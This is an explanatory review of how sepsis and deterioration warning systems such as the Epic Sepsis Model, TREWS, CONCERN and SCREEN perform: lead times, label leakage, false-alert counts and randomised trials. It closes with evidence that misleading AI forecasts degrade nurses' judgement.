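Nobody observes the moment when sepsis begins, so researchers who measure how far an alert precedes onset have to reconstruct that moment from the record, using one of several definitions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared three of them in a silent trial at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, covering 198,494 visits and hospital stays. The median lead time was 3.4 hours by Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, 4.5 hours by the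 definition behind American hospital quality reports, and 1.4 hours by the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to count cases. The number of patients with sepsis also varied, from 2,366 to 5,832.

Doctors often treat sepsis before a patient meets any of these definitions. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before onset by Sepsis-3. An alert three hours before onset would have come four hours after that time. People reading a case description probably recognise sepsis sooner than people on a busy shift, so the true gap may be smaller.

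### How a model learns from clinicians' worry

A model trained on old records uses whatever predicted sepsis in them, including the actions of doctors who already suspected it. Patients whose doctors ordered blood cultures and antibiotics were much more likely to have sepsis. If those orders are among the model's inputs, it will raise a patient's score because the doctor is worried. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer the model is supposed to predict.

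A model that relies on drug orders can look accurate and early on old records, because the orders often precede the formal onset of the condition, but it would be of little use to the doctor who placed them and already suspected trouble. Removing drug orders from the model's inputs solves only part of the problem, because the presence of a test result also shows that someone thought the test was needed.

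Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy depends on when its predictions are made. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version combined weighted items from the record, including antibiotics, into a score from 0 to 100. Using data from 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them involving sepsis, the researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

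| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The researchers counted the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as the first sign of treatment. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, that order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When the researchers included only predictions made before the order, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

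Leakage is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because records also contain less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they moved the cut-off from the time patients met the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it depended more on what clinicians had already done.

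The researchers' test of recognition is also strict, because it counts orders for lactate tests and fluids, which doctors give for many reasons besides sepsis. But the Epic model did little better, with an AUROC of 0.55, when they ignored the diagnostic tests and counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or fluids.

### The first Epic model in two Houston emergency departments

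In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis model on patients at their own hospital. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used billing codes to define when sepsis begins. He considered that definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

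That study covered hospital inpatients. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the same version on all 145,885 adult visits to two public emergency departments in Houston in 2023. The model updated each patient's score every 15 minutes. If the score had reached 6, Epic's recommended threshold, a pop-up appeared when a doctor or nurse opened the chart.

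The researchers dated onset from a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, a measure of how badly the organs are failing, in patients whose doctors had ordered both a blood culture and an antibiotic. They calculated the model's accuracy in two ways.

| | Sepsis at any time in the visit or stay | Sepsis within six hours after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41% (2,253 of 5,433) | 14.7% (550 of 3,730) |
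| Positive predictive value | 31% | 7.6% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 2.2 | 12 |

Even the 14.7% figure is generous, because it leaves out 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alerts came outside the six-hour window, some of them after onset. Among all patients with sepsis, the model flagged about 10% in the six hours before onset.

The median lead time was 0 minutes, so about half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset. The middle 80% ranged from nearly seven hours after onset to 12 hours before it. Ostermayer and colleagues give inconsistent counts of alerts within the six hours before onset, 550 in one place and 1,126 in another. Even the higher count would raise the share of all sepsis cases with a timely alert to only about 21%.

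The researchers also simulated random alerts and concluded that the model did only marginally better, which understates the difference. Random alerts had a sensitivity of 1.3% within the six-hour window, less than a tenth of the model's. The two were similar in specificity and in the share of patients without an alert who did not have sepsis, but almost any system does well on those measures when the illness is rare. The model could recognise sepsis to some extent, but it missed most cases, and its alerts for the rest were often late.

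The study's pop-up appeared only when somebody opened the chart, so the display may have caused some of the delay. Clinicians could also see the alerts during the study, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to define sepsis. If so, the model would look more accurate than it was.

### Epic's second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. They tested both versions on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems.

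The second version did better at every site. The table shows its results when each site's cut-off is set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. "First order" means the earliest request for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
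| Median lead time to onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median lead time to the first order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This is the best evidence that the Epic model can now alert clinicians before they act. Its AUROC barely changes when the analysis counts only predictions made before the first order, whereas the first version's AUROC fell to chance in the study by Kamran and colleagues. In Oregon, measuring lead time to the first order still cuts the median from 10.3 hours to 3.4, and at least a quarter of the correctly flagged patients had no lead time.

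However, the medians cover only the patients whom the model flagged in time and leave out the other 40%. The analysis also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Epic advises against relying on scores that early without a blood count. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model flagged 42% to 54% of all patients with sepsis before onset. Some of them would have been obviously ill on arrival, but an emergency department can't rely on the tool to catch those it couldn't score.

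The alerts were also live at all four sites, so some of the first orders may have been responses to them. The study therefore can't show how soon clinicians would have acted on their own. Silent trials avoid this problem because clinicians don't see the alerts.

In the silent trial by Dutta and colleagues, the second version had an AUROC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition. They report no significant loss of accuracy when they counted only predictions made before treatment. This offers limited reassurance, because they dated Sepsis-3 onset from the culture or antibiotics, so excluding predictions made after those orders changed almost nothing. In a harder test, which excluded predictions made after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75, still well above chance. Some of the drop may have come from comparing sicker patients with one another, since another measure of accuracy, which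 tends to rise when more of the patients have sepsis, went up.

The median of 3.4 hours in this trial is therefore roughly the time from the model reaching its cut-off to a culture or antibiotics. But at that cut-off the model would have flagged 21% of all visits and stays, and only 11% of flagged patients had sepsis.

### One false alert or many

The number of false alerts also depends on how researchers count them. If a patient without sepsis has a high score for ten hours, that is one mistake when they count patients and ten when they count hourly scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, counted both ways in a silent trial of 31,951 emergency visits and hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system. They used the second Epic version without training it on local patients.

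The count by patient used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the entire stay for everyone else. By this count, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and produced 6 false alerts for each correct one. The median lead time was two hours.

For the count by prediction, they checked every hour, for each patient, whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each correct one. This count is closer to what a nurse has to judge when an alert appears, which is whether the patient will become septic soon rather than at some point in the stay.

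The 24 may overstate the number of messages a nurse would receive, because hospitals often mute repeat alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alert can suppress a later alert that would have come shortly before onset.

The model's prediction-level accuracy was higher at other hospitals. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 over an eight-hour horizon, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. Both teams tested versions that the hospitals had trained on their own patients, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, clinicians at the four health systems would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who became septic within the next 12 hours.

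### A vendor's model for children

Sepsis is much rarer among children. About one visit in 300 involved sepsis at the two paediatric emergency departments in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model*. At that rate, a hypothetical system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would give about 37 false alerts for each correct one.

The independent researchers counted a high score in the model's favour only if it triggered a timely alert at the threshold the hospitals used. By this standard, the model performed substantially worse than its vendor had reported. The researchers attribute such gaps to differences in how hospitals work, which children they treat and what staff record.

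There was also little time for the alert to arrive before clinicians suspected sepsis. Before the departments introduced it, children with sepsis waited an average of 112 minutes for their first antibiotic. Afterwards the average was 102 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

### TREWS and its 5.7 hours

Saria's group at Johns Hopkins worked with her company, Bayesian Health, to develop the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a rival to the Epic model. TREWS tracks changes in a patient's measurements and looks for several patterns of sepsis, since the course of the illness varies between patients. It also accounts for other conditions that could explain an abnormal reading, such as long-standing kidney disease in a patient with a poor kidney test result. Clinicians who open an alert can see the analysis and record whether they think the patient has sepsis.

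Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, followed the use of the TREWS sepsis alert system at five hospitals over two years. Of 469,419 patient visits and stays, 9,805 involved sepsis, and TREWS flagged 8,033 of these (82%). It flagged 31,591 visits and stays in total, which gives a positive predictive value of about 25%, or roughly three false alerts for each correct one.

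The first Epic version in Houston flagged 41% of cases over the whole visit or stay, with a positive predictive value of 31%. TREWS flagged twice that share of cases, with only slightly more false alerts for each correct one. However, the two studies defined sepsis differently, and TREWS's developers evaluated their own system.

Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or 10,644 patients, but only about half of those patients met the study's sepsis criteria. The criteria may have missed real cases, or the alerts may have swayed some clinicians.

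An alert system can have high sensitivity over a whole stay even if its alerts come late. Of the 8,033 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged, Henry and colleagues identified 3,775 (47%) who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within the following 24 hours. The rest include patients for whom the alert was late in practical terms, because their doctors had already ordered antibiotics.

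The best-known figure for TREWS's lead time is 5.7 hours. Cleveland Clinic (2025), which has invested in Bayesian Health, says "5.7 hours earlier" in a news release but does not say earlier than what. The American Medical Association's article *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* says that TREWS detected sepsis hours earlier than traditional methods, without defining those methods. Neither source gives a reason to think the alerts came 5.7 hours before doctors suspected sepsis. Henry and colleagues report a different measure, finding that doctors ordered antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner after an alert if someone had promptly confirmed it.

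Cleveland Clinic also reports that the software alerted clinicians before antibiotics were given in seven times as many cases as older rule-based alerts did at one of its hospitals. Comparing the timing of alerts and antibiotics is the right measure, but the release doesn't give the number of cases, and a sevenfold rise from very few could still be a small share.

Clinicians may prefer a later alert. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the developers responded to feedback at one hospital by making TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. This probably made the alerts more believable but eliminated some of the earliest ones. It also made TREWS less able to find patients who don't yet look sick, as Saria had promised, although a blood test can reveal a failing organ before anyone notices it at the bedside.

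### CONCERN and its 42 hours

CONCERN, Rossetti's system, is meant to infer clinicians' worry from nurses' record-keeping. It updates each patient's score every hour and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list, without interrupting anyone. In Rossetti and colleagues' trial, the icon appeared only after a patient had been in hospital for 24 hours, so the system doesn't help at the triage desk or in the waiting room.

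Rossetti and colleagues write that CONCERN can predict deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other early warning systems. This matches the gap in their earlier comparison with NEWS, where CONCERN gave warning 48 hours before an event and NEWS gave it 6 hours before. Like the 14:00 alarm in the example of the man on the ward, the figure measures one score's lead over another, not CONCERN's lead over a clinician.

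The choice of events complicates the claim further. The researchers trained the model to predict deterioration within 24 hours, so during training a high score 48 hours before an event counted as a mistake. They also counted transfers to intensive care and calls to a rapid response team as deterioration, and both are clinicians' decisions. The model therefore partly predicts when staff will decide that a patient needs more help.

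CONCERN can still be useful, because it is meant to inform the rest of the team, and label leakage is a flaw only if the alert goes back to the person whose worry produced it. To find out how much time CONCERN gains, researchers would have to compare when the icon turned red with when the nurse first called the doctor.

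## Whether earlier warnings change what happens to patients

Researchers can test whether an early warning system helps patients without knowing how much time it gains. They compare patients whose clinicians see the alerts with similar patients whose clinicians do not, and count the deaths in each group. The comparison is most reliable when researchers assign the alerts at random. Several trials have randomised whole hospital units, because a nurse who sees alerts for half her patients might change how she watches the others.

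### CONCERN and a third fewer deaths

Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to show CONCERN's coloured icon or to continue with usual care. The trial ran for a year in each of two health systems between October 2020 and October 2022 and covered 60,893 hospital stays. It left out patients who were receiving palliative care or had do-not-resuscitate orders. Staff had training on the icon, but the rules on when to call for help stayed the same in both groups.

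| First event in the stay | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | 0.84 (could be chance) |

A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occur among patients who are still at risk. A ratio of 0.64 means the death rate was about 36% lower for patients on CONCERN units than for patients on comparison units, with a plausible range of 22% to 47%. NEJM Clinician expresses the absolute difference as one fewer death for every 250 patients.

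Patients often moved between units, which complicates a trial that randomises units. When a patient moved to a unit in the other group, the researchers switched the patient to that group. They attributed each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. They adjusted for age, sex, race, ethnicity, other illnesses, health system and time in intensive care. The adjustment for time in intensive care matters because, by chance, the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had 9. The researchers dropped a planned analysis by unit because so many patients moved, according to the supplement to the published paper, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*.

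The count of deaths apparently leaves out patients who died after a transfer to intensive care, because the analysis followed each patient only to the first event and so recorded only the transfer. In each group, the first events and the patients who went home without one add up exactly to the number of stays, which suggests that each stay was counted once. The missing deaths could make CONCERN look more effective than it was if its icon led staff to transfer some patients to intensive care who then died anyway.

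Deaths that followed another event probably don't explain the whole result. A transfer, sepsis or a cardiac arrest came first in 6.3% of CONCERN stays and 7.5% of usual-care stays. If 10% of the usual-care patients who had such an event then died, about 18% of those in the CONCERN group would have had to die for the overall death rates to be equal. A count of all deaths in each group would settle the question.

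The rise in transfers fits Rossetti's explanation that the doctor learns of the nurse's worry sooner and moves the patient while treatment can still help. Hospitals also need room for these patients, and Peter Liu, in a commentary for JournalFeed, advises adding intensive care capacity before adopting the system. Stays were shorter on CONCERN units, averaging 6.6 days compared with 7.2, which would free some ward beds.

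This is the strongest evidence so far that a machine-learning warning can prevent deaths on hospital wards. However, it comes from one trial, run by the system's developers during a pandemic, and a fall of a third is surprisingly large for an icon that staff don't have to act on, so an independent trial would be very valuable.

### SCREEN: a simple alert, with harms as well as benefits

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2025) reports on SCREEN, a trial of a much simpler alert at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The software alerted a patient's nurse and doctor when the patient met at least two of the three qSOFA criteria within 12 hours. According to NEJM Clinician, staff received training, and the hospitals expected them to acknowledge each alert, record an assessment and consider further steps.

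SCREEN used a stepped-wedge design. The alert first ran silently on all 45 wards. The researchers then made it visible on five wards at a time, in random order and usually at two-month intervals, until every ward had it. This design suits a hospital that intends to introduce the alert everywhere, but patients with visible alerts were mostly treated later in the trial than those without. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the pandemic mainly affected the group with visible alerts.

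Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 patients.

| Outcome | With alerts | Without alerts | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 15% lower risk |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 14% lower risk |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 12% lower odds |
| Emergency call for a cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 24% higher odds |
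| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 20% higher odds |
| New *C. difficile* infection of the gut | 0.6% | 0.5% | 30% higher odds |

Almost the same share of patients died in both groups, and the benefit appears only after adjustment. That does not necessarily make it suspect, because death rates can change during a trial. Suppose deaths on wards without alerts rise from 3% before the pandemic to 4% at its height. A ward with alerts and a 3.4% death rate at the height of the pandemic looks worse than the early wards, but its rate is 15% lower than that of wards without alerts at the same time. The researchers also published their method in advance, in *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, so they did not choose it to suit the result.

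Still, the conclusion depends heavily on whether the model adjusted correctly for the pandemic. Patients with alerts more often had COVID-19 at admission (11.8% compared with 5.2%) and more often had a weakened immune system, which suggests that they were sicker. But fewer of them met the qSOFA criteria (14.6% compared with 17.6%), which suggests the opposite. Staff who know that certain readings set off an alert may also record those readings differently.

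Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* also objects to the choice of outcome, because a patient who went home after four days and died there the following week counts as a survivor. The median stay was under four days, so for most patients "90-day" mortality covers only the first few days.

The harms deserve as much weight as the benefit, because the estimates of both depend on similar statistical adjustments. The increase in *C. difficile* is easy to explain, since antibiotics allow the bacterium to flourish and patients who triggered a visible alert were more likely to receive new ones (81% compared with 72%). The increase in dialysis is harder to explain. COVID-19 often damages the kidneys, so patients with visible alerts may have been sicker in ways the statistical model did not fully adjust for. If so, the model may also have underestimated the survival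 benefit.

SCREEN therefore gives some support to simple sepsis alerts on wards, but another hospital could not count on a 15% fall in deaths.

### Smaller trials, and a large one without results

Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, describe two randomised trials of machine-learning sepsis alerts with very different results. In one, Shimabukuro and colleagues studied 142 adults in two intensive care units. One group was monitored with the model, and the charge nurse received a telephone call when it flagged a patient. The other group was monitored with the hospital's existing rule-based detector. The death rate was 12.4 percentage points lower with the model, and the average stay was 10.3 days compared with 13.0. With about 70 patients in each group, the difference in death rates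 is roughly nine deaths, too few to be confident about the size of the effect.

Scott and colleagues used a stepped-wedge design to test a model for septic shock across 1,331 visits to four paediatric emergency departments. Clinicians gave early sepsis treatment in 39.0% of visits when they could see the alerts and 38.9% when they could not. The alerts did not materially change how many children developed shock or how soon they received antibiotics.

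Pooling the early trials does not resolve the disagreement. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven randomised trials with 3,409 sepsis patients, from a search that ended before SCREEN appeared. The odds of death were 0.84 times as high with alerts, but the plausible range ran from 0.60 (a large benefit) to 1.18 (a modest harm). Patients received antibiotics about five minutes sooner, which could easily be due to chance. The reviewers conclude that guidelines should reconsider recommending sepsis screening, but their result does not rule out a benefit as large as SCREEN's.

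The SEPTIC trial should be more informative about emergency departments. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, researchers randomly assigned 25,668 adults who met the SIRS criteria to one of four groups: a pop-up for the nurse, a pop-up for the prescribing clinician, both, or neither. Each type of alert was used for half of the patients, so data from the whole trial can help measure the effect of each.

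The trial excluded patients whose sepsis treatment was already under way, so it tests only alerts that could still speed treatment. In the groups without alerts, the software recorded when an alert would have appeared, so all four groups have the same starting point. Syfrah (2023), a copy of the trial's registration, shows that enrolment at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospitals ended in April 2024. The results remain unpublished, and the only paper listed in the registration is a protocol from August 2025.

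SEPTIC's main outcome is whether a patient had a lactate test, two blood cultures and a new intravenous antibiotic within three hours of the first alert. About 160 patients a day entered the trial, and many of them will not have had sepsis, because SIRS criteria are easy to meet. A higher treatment rate would be an improvement only if the extra antibiotics went mainly to people with an infection.

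### Comparisons without randomisation

Most other evidence comes from hospitals that switched a system on and looked at what happened next. The best of these studies compare the patients with alerts to a similar group.

Gallo and colleagues, whose work Kosmidis and colleagues also review, compared patients just above and just below an alert threshold at four general medicine units. A high enough score on the Epic Deterioration Index, Epic's general early warning model, alerted staff and prompted a meeting between nurse and physician. Patients on either side of the threshold were nearly equally ill, but only those above it got the meeting. Among 963 patients near the threshold, the need to escalate care was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert and meeting. This is fairly convincing for patients near the threshold, but it provides little evidence about the sickest patients, who score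 far above it.

Gallo's result also shows that escalation is hard to interpret. Fewer escalations may mean that staff treated patients before they needed to be escalated, and the additional transfers in the CONCERN trial may mean that staff moved patients in time. Either change could also be harmful, so deaths and lasting damage are better measures of success.

Verma and colleagues compared 13,649 general medicine admissions before and after a Canadian hospital introduced CHARTwatch, another machine-learning system. The risk of death, excluding patients in palliative care, was 26% lower afterwards. When they compared this change with the change on specialist wards that had no alerts, the estimated reduction was similar, at 21%, but much less certain, with a plausible range from a 50% fall to a 24% rise.

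The evaluation of COMPOSER, the sepsis model from UC San Diego, had no such wards for comparison. Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 adults with sepsis at two emergency departments. They fitted a statistical model to 705 days of data from before the launch and used it to predict what would have happened without COMPOSER, allowing for the season and differences between patients. The actual death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than predicted, and the share of patients who received all the recommended sepsis treatments was 5 points higher than predicted.

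Better treatment could well explain why there were fewer deaths. But the prediction has the usual weakness of a before-and-after study, since it can't separate the software's effect from that of anything else that improved at the same time.

A sepsis alert can also lower the death rate by changing who receives the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital recognises 100 patients with sepsis and 20 of them die. An alert then identifies 25 more patients with milder sepsis, one of whom dies. The death rate falls from 20% to 16.8% although the alert has saved nobody. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* (2017) reports a similar pattern at a 900-bed teaching hospital. After the emergency department introduced an alert and a sepsis response team, the odds of death fell by 29%, but staff were also identifying patients with less severe abnormalities. The researchers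 adjusted for differences between the patients, which should remove part of this effect.

Nahass and colleagues studied a system that calls the hospital's rapid response team automatically, which is sensible because the warning no longer depends on a busy nurse to pass it on. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports fewer inpatient deaths and more calls to the team after the system was introduced. An earlier randomised trial gives some reason for caution. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014), software either sent alerts about patients on eight medical units straight to the rapid response team or kept them hidden. Among 571 patients, 17.8% of those whose alerts were sent went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden.

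### What TREWS's 18% compares

The best-known outcome figure for a sepsis model comes from a 2022 study of TREWS by Adams, Henry and colleagues. It covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were 18.7% less likely to die in hospital than the others, a difference of 3.3 percentage points.

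Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the comparison measures the effect of a prompt response, not of installing TREWS. Clinicians also decided which alerts to confirm quickly, and their reasons may have affected the patients' chances of survival. For example, an alert is easier to confirm for a patient with a fever and an obvious chest infection than for an elderly man with heart failure, confusion and no fever, who is harder to diagnose and more likely to die however quickly clinicians respond.

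To illustrate how large the effect of this could be with invented figures, suppose that 10% of patients with typical symptoms die, 25% of those with unusual symptoms die, and prompt confirmation changes neither rate.

| | Typical symptoms | Unusual symptoms | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 80% | 20% | 13% |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 60% | 40% | 16% |

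The death rate is about 19% lower in the confirmed group only because that group contains more typical patients. The difference would disappear if the groups were compared separately for typical and unusual patients.

Adams and colleagues adjusted this kind of comparison for how patients presented and how ill they were, so their figure already excludes whatever part of the difference those measurements explain. They could not adjust for factors missing from the record. A short-staffed ward may be slow to confirm alerts and to do everything else. A patient who collapses an hour after the alert may die before anyone has time to open it, and so be counted in the unconfirmed group. Confounding can also work in the other direction, since clinicians may hurry to confirm alerts for the patients who look sickest. The result is good evidence that patients do better when staff respond promptly, but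 a poor estimate of how many deaths TREWS prevents.

### From alert to benefit

A correct alert saves a life only if a clinician sees it, believes it and acts sooner than she otherwise would have, and if the patient's illness responds to the earlier treatment. Losses at each step add up quickly, as another invented example shows.

| Step | Share who pass it | Patients left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
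| A clinician sees the alert in time | 80% | 800 |
| She believes it | 50% | 400 |
| She treats the patient sooner than she would have | 50% | 200 |
| The earlier treatment prevents a death | 10% | 20 |

If 15% of these patients would die without the alert, 13% would die with it. That is a worthwhile benefit, but a trial would need about 4,700 truly ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues pooled seven trials with a total of 3,409 patients with sepsis.

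The disappointing studies failed at different steps. In *Lessons Learned from Sepsis Microlearning Intervention*, hardly any nurses opened the material, so it could not have changed many patients' care. Doctors in the Dutch MARS-ED trial saw the risk score but had a low opinion of it, and changed only one treatment plan.

In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), the warnings reached a nurse but did not change transfers to intensive care. This may be because a ward nurse cannot admit a patient to intensive care and so could do little about the warning. In the 2014 trial, the alerts went to the rapid response team, but the share of patients transferred was still almost the same. Perhaps the team judged that the patients did not need intensive care, or perhaps the patients would have been transferred without the alert.

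Scott's alert for children did not change treatment. Emergency clinicians who were already worried about sepsis may have learned little from it. An early alert does not guarantee faster treatment either. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians*, a conference poster, reports that patients whose alert came before the antibiotic order received antibiotics 0.9 hours later than those whose alert came after it. Doctors probably treated the obvious cases before the alert fired and were slower with the others despite the warning. The alert itself is unlikely to have delayed anyone's treatment.

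In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged the alerts for 73% of flagged patients, and flagged patients were about twice as likely to have intravenous fluids ordered within 12 hours, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*. It is uncertain whether the additional treatment helped more patients than it harmed.

A warning can be useful even when treatment cannot save the patient. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, found that do-not-resuscitate orders rose from 99 to 135 after a British hospital began sending abnormal vital signs to its rapid response team. Some of those patients may have avoided a futile and distressing attempt to restart the heart, a benefit that death counts do not measure.

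### A simple rule with a good response

Subbe and colleagues' system used no machine learning. It relayed abnormal readings to people who could act on them, and staff gave more fluids, antibiotics and drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 8.1% of patients (173 of 2,139) to 6.5% (147 of 2,263). SCREEN used an even cruder trigger, qSOFA, which misses most patients with sepsis at an early stage, but combined it with training and an expected response. In *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues also favour simple triggers with a low threshold over scores that add up points, in a hospital where staff feel responsible for responding.

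The model may still matter. Subbe's study was a before-and-after comparison, with the weaknesses of that design. Of the two large randomised trials with results on deaths, CONCERN, which uses a complex model and has no compulsory response, found a bigger benefit than SCREEN. In Shimabukuro's small trial, which compared a model directly with a rule, the model did better, although the telephone call to the charge nurse may have contributed.

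A better model also makes it easier for staff to respond properly to each alert. Suppose each alert takes a response team 20 minutes. If one alert in five is correct, the team spends 100 minutes for each truly ill patient it finds. If one in 15 is correct, it spends five hours, and staff will probably start to skip alerts. A simple rule may therefore work well on a ward where many patients are seriously ill but poorly in a waiting room where few are, because more of its alerts there will be false.

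A hospital could separate the two effects by randomising its wards to four arrangements: a simple rule or a machine-learning model, each with or without a team that must visit every flagged patient. Many evaluations instead compare having both a new model and a new team with having neither, so they cannot show which of the two helped.

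## Whether clinicians catch the machine's errors

Any decision aid is sometimes wrong, and hospitals rely on clinicians to notice when it is. Some researchers have tested whether they do by showing clinicians wrong advice in an experiment and comparing their decisions with those of clinicians who had better advice or none. Others have reviewed records from clinics that already use such software to see how clinicians responded to its mistakes.

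### Nurses watching patients from a distance

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the experiment closest to triage. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to act as nurses monitoring patients remotely. Each participant worked through ten cases from old intensive care records. For each case, participants saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results on a display and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

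For some cases she saw only this display. For others she also saw an AI forecast of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, AI annotations marking the most important readings, or both. She did well if her concern was high for patients who had an emergency and low for the rest.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than they did without AI when the forecasts were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the forecasts were most misleading.

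A fall can exceed 100% because the percentages describe changes in how well participants told the two kinds of patient apart. Suppose a nurse without AI rates her concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 60% widens the gap to 4.8. A fall of 100% closes it, so she worries equally about both. A fall of 120% reverses it to −0.6, so she worries slightly more about the patients who are safe.

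The participants could often have caught these errors. Without the algorithm, nurses easily handled some of the cases it struggled with, but they misjudged the same cases after seeing a misleading forecast.

Adding explanatory annotations to the forecasts did not significantly change the results, even when the marked readings did not support the forecast. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the forecast, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Annotations without a forecast had a similar but weaker effect. This is discouraging for triage aids that show a suggested level with reasons, because a nurse may take in the level and skim the rest.

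Participants in this experiment did not reliably recognise which forecasts were wrong. Morey and colleagues found no sign that they were making less effort or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. Participants also had only one task, so the usual theory of complacency, in which other tasks draw attention away from a reliable machine, does not fit well. If the difficulty lies in recognising errors, giving nurses more time to check would solve only part of the problem.

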